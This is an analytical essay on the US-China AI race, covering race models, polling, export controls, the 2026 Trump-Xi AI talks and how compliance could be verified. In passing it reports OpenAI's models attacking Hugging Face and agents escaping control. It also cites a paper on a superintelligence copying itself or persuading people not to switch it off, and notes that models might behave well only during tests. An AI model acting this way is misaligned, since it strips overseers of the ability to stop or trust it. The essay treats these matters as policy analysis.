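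A longer lead can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the follower can gamble by using a technology it doesn't yet understand. The follower waits if it has little chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing. A very hostile follower that is behind but still capable may gamble. In that case, the danger falls if the follower catches up. Players in the 2026 experiment were also more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they fell behind.

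This is awkward for anyone who wants to both frighten China and lengthen the American lead, because China could act recklessly if the lead is too short to make it give up.

Some advocates answer that an American victory would be safer because American developers are more careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that subsidizing the more careful developers does not reliably improve safety unless they are much more careful than their competitors. For the advocates' argument to hold, American developers would therefore have to be much more careful than Chinese ones, and the incidents of 2026 make that harder to assume.

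### When safer technology leads to more risk

Safety research can also lead developers to take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. Suppose a company can release a cautious model with a 5 percent chance of disaster or a more powerful one with a 20 percent chance, and it chooses the cautious one. Researchers then reduce the powerful model's risk to 12 percent. If the company now decides that the powerful model is safe enough and releases it instead, the safety improvement has raised the chance of disaster from 5 to 12 percent. If the researchers had reduced the powerful model's risk to 4 percent, the same switch would have lowered the chance of disaster.

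Stafford and colleagues found that this effect can weaken or even reverse the benefit of safety research. It is less of a problem when enmity is high, because states already using their riskiest technology can't switch to something riskier. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager, Emery-Xu and others, in which competition can cancel all the benefit of a breakthrough. It adds in a footnote that an overall increase in risk is "highly unlikely to apply in practice", since it requires restrictive assumptions.

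*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is more encouraging about safety research, finding that faster progress on safety makes it easier for rivals to pace themselves. But racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can.

Jake Sullivan compares AI safety to railroad safety standards, which let trains run faster. In that comparison, risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when a technology becomes safer, is a benefit. But if commanders respond to a more reliable system by letting it make more decisions, they gain speed and may face as much danger as before. Advocates therefore can't promise officials the full gain in speed and also promise the public the full reduction in accidents.

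### What the models leave out

All these race models assume that developers must give up some performance to gain safety. Supporters of the strong claim deny this for some measures, such as security that stops a rival from stealing an AI model. The race models are more useful for judging measures that slow developers down, such as a long test before release.

The models also treat enmity as a fixed number in each race, although the security dilemma is about how enmity grows. Emery-Xu and colleagues list other omissions, including spying, agreements between rivals and a state's choice of how much to spend. A follower can't bomb a data center or blockade Taiwan, so the models leave out the outcome that worries Werner most. Nobody can measure enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models can show why hostility is dangerous but not how much danger a particular speech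 adds.

### The defense of the framing

Safety advocates who talk about China can fairly say that others used race rhetoric first. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about its spread in November 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Vladimir Putin had said that year that the leading nation in AI would rule the world. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) called this view common in the world's capitals, though it also warned that talk of an arms race created new risks. This defense is weaker for the heads of AI companies. According to Werner, the early writings of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman show a deep conviction that the winner would take all.

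Advocates also say that refusing to talk about China leaves the argument to opponents of safety, such as Ted Cruz. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". A senator who believes this will want to know how a safety bill affects the race. Werner, who opposes framing safety in national-security terms, concedes that doing so is essentially the only effective way to get both parties to commit government resources.

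The race model gives this defense some support. If enmity is already 0.8 and the lead is 0.2, safety is 0.25. If advocates win security measures that increase the lead to 0.3, safety rises to 0.375. Even if their speeches pushed enmity to its maximum of 1, safety would be 0.3, slightly better than before. Harsh rhetoric reduces safety more where relations are still fairly good, because enmity has further to rise.

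That calculation assumes that the speeches produce better security. Advocates may instead help establish beating China as the test for every policy, and some useful measures will fail that test. A 30-day delay before releasing a dangerous model may be wise even if it shrinks the United States' lead, but someone who has promised that safety helps America win will find it hard to defend such a delay. Officials may also take the race more seriously when they hear about it from people they expected to object to it.

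Advocates can reduce the risk by arguing for protecting model weights from criminals and foreign spies without claiming that the United States must dominate AI, and by supporting testing on the grounds that it prevents accidents. But it is hard to leave China out of the argument altogether. Khlaaf and West blame arms-race thinking for weaker safety standards, yet they also warn that the weaker standards may put the American military at a disadvantage against China.

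## Is there evidence that this framing has intensified the race?

Talk of a race could intensify it by changing American opinion or policy, or by provoking a response from China. Evidence of either effect has to show that the talk caused it. A senator who mentions China before voting for chip controls might have supported them anyway, and China might have built up its chip industry whatever Americans said.

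Companies, politicians and defense officials have described AI as a race with China since 2017, and only some of them care much about safety. So even proof that race language speeds up AI would not show how much of the effect came from safety advocates using it.

### Experiments on American opinion

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based at Oxford, and published the results in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment from the survey in which everyone first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. A second read a nationalist text arguing for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, with a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. A third read that the race could cause a nuclear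 catastrophe, and that Elon Musk thought competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. A fourth read about the same dangers and then about Stephen Hawking's hope that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

People then said whether they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. The table shows the share who agreed, based on the answers in GovAI's *Appendix B*.

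| Extra text | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

The nationalist text did not increase support for military AI. The only clear effect GovAI reports is that the war-risk text cut agreement with military investment "by 27%". That is a fall in the average score from roughly 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent.

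The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.06

or six percentage points. The nationalist text could have changed the views of 3 percent of Americans without Zhang and Dafoe being able to tell. Everyone in the experiment had also just read about an arms race, so it doesn't show how people respond when nobody mentions one. None of the texts made the advocates' argument that safety would help the United States win.

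People who wanted more military AI were about as likely as others to want cooperation with China (the correlation between the two answers was −0.05), so persuading people to support one would not necessarily turn them against the other.

### What newer polls add

Opponents of regulation have had years to persuade voters that safety rules would help China, but Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that they have mostly failed. In April 2026, Change Research, the polling firm he works for, asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and the American lead. A majority chose stricter rules, and more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. The firm's March 2025 poll had similar results, although most voters in it also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down.

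Swartz doesn't publish the exact shares. The question presented the trade-off with China to everyone, so the results can't show how much mentioning China changed people's answers. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll that supports the same conclusion, but a coalition of artists' groups that campaigns for limits on AI paid for the poll.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries judged regulations with different combinations of features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The experiment didn't test whether talk of a rival changes these preferences.

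Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard messages about AI in July and August. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men then supported a binding international agreement. In this small sample, fear of China did not simply make people want faster AI development.

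The message that worked best with both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then described the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. It proposed stronger export controls on chips, among other policies, but did not rely on beating China to justify safety rules.

In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72 percent rated the importance of U.S. leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were hardly more worried about Chinese leadership. If talk of an AI race were the main source of that worry, people who follow AI would probably worry more, because they hear more of that talk. RAND thinks the worry comes from broader attitudes toward China.

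Americans also overrate Chinese AI. In a June survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), three times as many said China was more advanced as said the United States was, though many were unsure. Race rhetoric may have encouraged this mistake, since warnings about China tend to emphasize how well it is doing, but DeepSeek's success could have had the same effect on its own.

### How companies used the race story

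The documentary evidence is stronger on policy than on public opinion. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

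These companies stood to gain government contracts. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion while its chief executive was warning about China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But the Pentagon might have wanted better software anyway. Officials also did not believe everything they heard, and one concluded that Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project "was just being used as a sales pitch".

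In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines how companies use the race to argue against regulation. His term "Regulation Sacrifice" refers to the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that this idea depends on three false assumptions: that a lead gained through deregulation would last, that rules greatly slow innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

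His best evidence comes from what companies wrote to the White House in March 2025, when it was preparing the AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that state laws could weaken national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The finished plan discouraged states from regulating AI, so the companies got part of what they had asked for. But Trump had already revoked Biden's safety order in January, and he might have followed the same policy without their letters.

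Officials' own explanations are better evidence of why they acted. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who found that every conversation with Biden's senior aides about AI returned to China. In May 2026, Trump cited America's lead when he canceled the signing of his order on voluntary testing, and the version he later signed was weaker. Belief in a race clearly weakened this safety measure, although technology executives had also lobbied against it. But belief in a race did not stop the Senate from voting 99 to 1 to protect state AI laws.

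Weaker rules may not have sped up the race much. Scott Alexander's estimate of the burden of safety rules implies that blocking them all would speed developers up by only four and a half days. Race rhetoric may therefore have done more to reduce precautions than to increase speed.

### What safety advocates added

Safety advocates probably had their greatest influence on export controls. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the controls partly to AI alignment researchers, who had argued that governments could control dangerous AI by controlling the chips it needs. At first they worried about misuse by anyone, but in 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China. Former staff of the Georgetown institute CSET then worked on the controls at the White House and the Commerce Department.

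Triolo, who opposes the controls, says this group played a large role in them. His account fits Transformer's, but both describe who influenced whom rather than what would have happened without that influence. Jake Sullivan and China's critics in Congress had their own reasons to restrict chips.

Anthropic has argued for safety and for winning at the same time. Triolo quotes Dario Amodei warning in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By July 2023, Amodei was telling the Senate that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Abiri reports that Anthropic, in its submission on the Action Plan, asked the government both to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment and to build up its ability to test powerful models.

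In 2026 Anthropic published a paper on competition with China that called for tighter enforcement of chip controls. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that the paper treats the next two years as decisive, even though Amodei had set an earlier date in a similar essay in January 2025. Such a deadline adds pressure to act now, and if it keeps moving, officials may always feel short of time. The criticism is fair, but nobody has shown that Anthropic's deadlines changed a particular decision in Washington.

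### What China says it wants

The framing's effect on China depends partly on what the Chinese government wants. On one reading, it mainly wants to catch up and use AI throughout its economy. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The country's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.

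China's behavior fits these documents. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which it would probably have to do to build AGI itself. Kyle Chan argued in a March 2026 commentary, summarized in Observatorio Global's *China is running multiple AI races*, that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also finds no obvious sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public".

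That qualification matters because a government could keep such a project secret. Others are more suspicious of China's intentions. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) says that Chinese developers closed the gap at the Communist Party's direction and with its help. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips, according to Abiri. In 2018, he had already ordered China to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies.

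Xi's speeches show that he wants China to be strong in AI, but he could want that for the country's factories and army without aiming at superintelligence. The public evidence favors the view that China's aims are industrial and military. It is weaker evidence about what China would do if it had more chips, because Chinese companies may be concentrating on efficiency only because they can't get the hardware to build ever larger models.

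Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote with Stephen Cave in 2018 about the dangers of race rhetoric, calls the idea of a race toward decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it distorts reality and could become self-fulfilling. Both could be true, but if China is still not racing toward AGI, nearly a decade of American race talk has not yet produced the Chinese response he fears. Transformer's article doesn't independently confirm his view, because it draws on a longer paper that the article's author wrote with him.

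### How China has responded

China has clearly responded to export controls. Triolo reports that by May 2025 it had restricted critical minerals and rare earths, and Huawei was trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. In 2023 the Chinese ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing other countries' technology. He was complaining about American actions, and describing them differently would probably not have calmed him.

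Anyone who blames safety advocates for the Chinese response should also take into account how far the controls held Chinese labs back.

The evidence from Chinese regulation is more ambiguous. In July 2023 the government issued rules on generative AI that dropped an earlier plan to license every service in advance. Abiri cites scholars who think competition with other countries shaped this change. China still required security assessments and obedience to "core socialist values", and it could have eased the rules simply to help its companies grow. Abiri concedes that the evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese officials debate policy in private.

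The most direct report of a reaction to American rhetoric comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America. She was in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

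This is only one person's account, but the harm it describes is plausible because China has experts whom such language could undercut. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements from leading figures in both countries and found worries on both sides about AI that escapes human control. However, the participant was objecting to official American language. None of the Chinese officials, executives and scholars quoted in these works says that American safety advocates' arguments led China to speed up.

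### Other reasons to go faster

AI companies would have strong reasons to race even if nobody in Washington mentioned China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, so none of them can safely wait for long. In his paper for the Hoover Institution, Niall Ferguson describes this race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers.

Better models also attract money, which pays for more chips and still better models. American politicians were already talking about a race with China in 2017, but the contest became much more intense after ChatGPT showed in late 2022 how many people wanted such a product. Commercial demand explains that timing better than the spread of race rhetoric does.

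The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI grew by about $1 billion between 2021 and 2024, while leading American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Even if race rhetoric caused the whole increase in the Pentagon's request, that would equal about 0.14 percent of the companies' spending. Rhetoric could still have helped companies indirectly, by making data center permits easier to get or by reassuring investors that the government would not slow them down, but nobody has measured those effects.

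Commercial rivalry and race rhetoric are also hard to separate. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reviews research on such rhetoric and attributes it largely to the treatment of AI as a security matter. Critics in the review add that the rhetoric serves technology companies' business interests. If so, commercial rivalry is partly a cause of the rhetoric, and a rise in both doesn't show that the rhetoric made companies move faster.

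The evidence fairly strongly suggests that belief in a race with China helped bring about export controls and weakened some American safety measures, but any estimate of how much faster AI has developed as a result is a guess. Safety advocates can reasonably accept some responsibility for the export controls and the Chinese effort to get around them. But no experiment or document shows that telling officials "safety will help us beat China" has made either country race harder.

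## Can the United States compete with China and still agree safety limits with it?

President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that he and Xi Jinping would set "joint guardrails" for super intelligence, or SI, his term for AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that he also said "whoever wins SI wins". Trump evidently thinks the two countries can race and cooperate at once. People who have studied the problem disagree about whether racing or cooperating has to come first, and some think the race has to stop.

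### Get ahead, then negotiate

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, makes the fullest case for getting ahead first. It estimates that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and describes two scenarios for 2028, when Anthropic expects AI to be powerful enough to transform economies and armies. In the first, the United States has that lead, and China must wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American labs release in 2028. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Chinese companies sell cheap systems around the world.

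Anthropic argues that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to skip careful testing and governments hesitate to regulate. It says a longer lead would ease both problems and give the US government more bargaining power. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese labs take the same precautions as American ones. In 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

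This plan is urgent only if transformative AI arrives around 2028. If AI instead improves gradually over decades, no particular two years will decide who sets the rules, and a country that falls behind can catch up.

A lead also helps safety only if developers use the extra time to make their models safer. A developer that pauses for six months would have one month of its lead left if it started seven months ahead, and a year left if it started 18 months ahead. But Anthropic recommends only tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports, none of which would make an American company test a model or wait. The companies would still be racing one another, and the people in Washington whom Qian asked could not say how large a lead would be enough.

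It is also unclear whether a large lead makes a rival more willing to negotiate. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. This supports Anthropic's position. But nuclear history suggests that a country that is far behind may refuse limits that would keep it there. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when it proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their strategic arsenals in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

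Nathan Leamer, who runs the group Build American AI, thinks the paper serves Anthropic's interests. In The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*, he accuses the company of using real dangers to justify regulations that would protect its market position. He says Anthropic wants strict safety rules at home before any negotiation with China, and that only Anthropic could cope with them. He also notes that the paper treats the most capable models as the most important part of the contest, which suits a company that sells expensive closed models.

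Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition. But the paper does not propose domestic safety rules, so Leamer has to rely on the company's lobbying elsewhere. He also accepts defenses against distillation and better enforcement of chip controls, and like Anthropic, he wants American AI to spread abroad. His stronger objection is that these controls won't persuade a foreign business to pay for the best model when a cheap one is good enough.

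Dario Amodei put more emphasis on slowing down in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Employees also supported pacing in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

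The essay partly fills the gap in the May paper by proposing a way to use a lead. But no company can take the second and third steps alone. Competitors that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's help. Amodei's sense of urgency depends on AI helping to build better AI, which he said was "starting to happen across the industry".

### Threaten to stop a rival's project

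Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had taken out the newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence. The state might start with cyberattacks on the computers training the model, then bomb the data centers if the cyberattacks failed. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try for sole control. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

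The attraction of this plan is that it needs neither trust nor a treaty. It also lets the United States keep competing, and the three want it to make more of its own chips. But the threat is believable only if carrying it out would make sense. A state has reason to attack if

p × w × D > R

where p is its estimate of the chance that the rival's project will lead to domination, w is the chance that an attack would stop the project, D is the harm of being dominated, and R is the harm it expects from retaliation.

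Suppose R is a tenth of D and an attack has a 50 percent chance of working. The state has reason to attack only if it thinks the project has more than a 20 percent chance of leading to domination. A government that considers superintelligence science fiction would put that chance near zero, so it would not attack, and its rival would have no attack to fear.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that cyberattacks might not work, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over activity that looks harmless. But if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast, a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The threat is therefore weak until superintelligence seems close, when it becomes very dangerous.

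Deterrence also conflicts with the security measures in the competitiveness case. It works only if each country can see and reach the other's projects, but RAND's highest security level is meant to keep out even the most capable foreign intelligence services. If American companies achieved that level, China would find it harder to stop an American bid for superintelligence by any means short of bombing.

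### Make a deal early

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, assume that China will build very powerful AI whatever the United States does. They think export controls can delay this but not prevent it. They add that ten times as much computing power gives much less than ten times the performance, so the larger American supply of chips will not keep the United States far ahead forever. If they are right, waiting for a commanding lead wastes time the two countries could use to negotiate.

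Under the deal Brundage and Werner proposed, Washington would reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. The two countries would develop safeguards against catastrophes and check each other's compliance, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They would otherwise keep competing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did while signing arms-control treaties and setting up hotlines. Brundage and Werner thought Trump's taste for deals made such an agreement more likely than it seemed, and he opened talks on AI with China 17 months later.

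They fear that Chinese leaders who saw American AI as a threat to their rule would cut corners on safety or combine their AI companies into one national champion. Reassuring those leaders would give them more room for precautions. American safety rules might also help, because Chinese officials who want guardrails could point out that the Americans had accepted some too. In Samm Sacks's account from Shanghai, a participant complained that the Action Plan had made guardrails harder to argue for. This gives the idea a little support, but nobody has shown that American restraint has changed a Chinese government decision.

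An early deal depends less on superintelligence being near than the other proposals do. A criminal could use either country's models to help make a pathogen long before superintelligence exists, and both governments would want to prevent that. The hard part is reassuring Beijing, which has little reason to believe that Washington means no harm while Washington restricts Chinese access to chips.

### Stay out of the race to superintelligence

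Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence, that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. If it would give that advantage, a rival about to lose would have good reason to attack. Developers in a hurry would have less time to learn how to control their AI, and whoever controlled it might become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. If superintelligence would not be decisive, a country has much less reason to race.

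Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each country would rather that both held back, but neither wants to hold back alone. The table gives illustrative values for a country's possible outcomes, where higher is better.

| | Country holds back | Country races |
|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Rival races | 1 | 2 |

If q is the country's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back, holding back is the better choice when

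4q + 1 × (1 − q) > 3q + 2 × (1 − q)

which simplifies to q > 0.5. The country should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival will probably do the same. Inspections that raise q from 0.4 to 0.6 could be enough to stop the race.

The result depends on valuing a solo victory at 3. If an official thinks American developers could safely control a superintelligence and values a solo victory at 5, racing is better whatever China does. So the main disagreement is about how hard alignment is, and a better estimate of the American lead won't settle it.

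*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, gives a pessimistic answer. It describes three dangers: a rival could overtake the country that started the race, the race could lead to war, and humans could lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third would threaten the winner too, because a superintelligence could spread copies of itself or persuade people not to switch it off. In a 2023 survey the paper cites, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

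The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would be decisive. He argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent attacker. If he is right and governments know it, war becomes less likely, but the danger of losing control of AI remains. The paper recommends that the United States improve safety both on its own and with other countries. That advice is sensible even if superintelligence is decades away, though it would then be less urgent.

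### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the Washington summit, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

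On 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes this part of his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The clearest result of the November talks was more limited. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. In the remarks reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for the two countries to guard against the safety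 risks of AI and keep it under human control, but did not mention the military.

Bessent's account is also ambiguous. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would allow it to act alone in minor ones. A human could be "involved" by approving every strike or by only watching a screen. Seven weeks earlier, Pete Hegseth had announced a new military command for autonomous warfare. Still, the understanding covers more than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, when they agreed only that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

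The "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

### What each side could check

CNAS argues for relying on verification instead of trust. How well that would work depends on what the two countries promise.

| Promise | What the other side could check | What could stay hidden |
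|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of training runs | Chip deliveries, electricity use, data center records | Smaller runs, gains from better methods |
| Test models before release | Published methods, results of shared tests | Unreleased models, models that behave well only during tests |
| Report serious incidents | Incidents that reach its own networks | Incidents that stay inside a company |
| Keep humans in military decisions | Official policy, some exercises | How weapons software works in combat |

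Very large training runs are the easiest to check. Suppose a country promised not to train any model with more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold in the 2024 Senate bill, and that each of its chips could do 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. A run of that size would need

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts. An inspector with access to electricity records would find that hard to miss.

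The limit would become less useful as training methods improved. Epoch AI estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed to train language models to a given level of performance every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued, a developer could get the same performance two years later with about 3,600 chips. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually they would be inspecting ordinary data centers.

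Brundage and Werner suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. But inspectors of AI training runs would depend much more on the host's cooperation, because a training run produces no signal abroad comparable to the tremors that spread far beyond a country when it sets off an underground explosion.

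A promise to keep humans in military decisions is much harder to verify. A weapon that waits for an officer's approval may look the same as one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step after the inspectors leave. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The incident channel needs less inspection, but a government can only warn of incidents it knows about. Even OpenAI apparently learned from Hugging Face that its own models had attacked the company. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus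 on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Congress has not yet required AI companies to report such incidents, although the FRONTIER Act would. Without reliable reports from its own companies, Washington could fail to warn Beijing about an escaped American agent, and Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. This risk gives safety advocates an argument for mandatory reporting that does not depend on beating China.

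### Did talk of winning prevent cooperation?

The 2026 talks are evidence against the strongest form of the critics' claim, that rhetoric about winning makes cooperation impossible. Trump and Bessent constantly spoke about staying ahead, but they still agreed to exchange warnings and limit military AI. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Xi agreed to these measures even though the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit.

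The talks are much weaker evidence against the milder claim that such language makes cooperation slower and less ambitious. Neither country has promised anything that would clearly slow its AI companies. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. McGuire thinks the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so even the existing talks could suffer.

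The summer's incidents may also have done more to bring about the talks than any change in how officials spoke. The two governments announced the incident channel about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Trump's personal relationship with Xi and both countries' wish to extend their trade truce probably helped. Nobody knows whether less talk of winning would have led to an earlier or better agreement.

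If both countries agreed to make their companies wait 30 days before releasing a dangerous model, the American lead of about seven months would stay about the same, so officials could accept the delay without giving up the race. But this agreement would be harder to verify, because a lab can use a finished model internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists.
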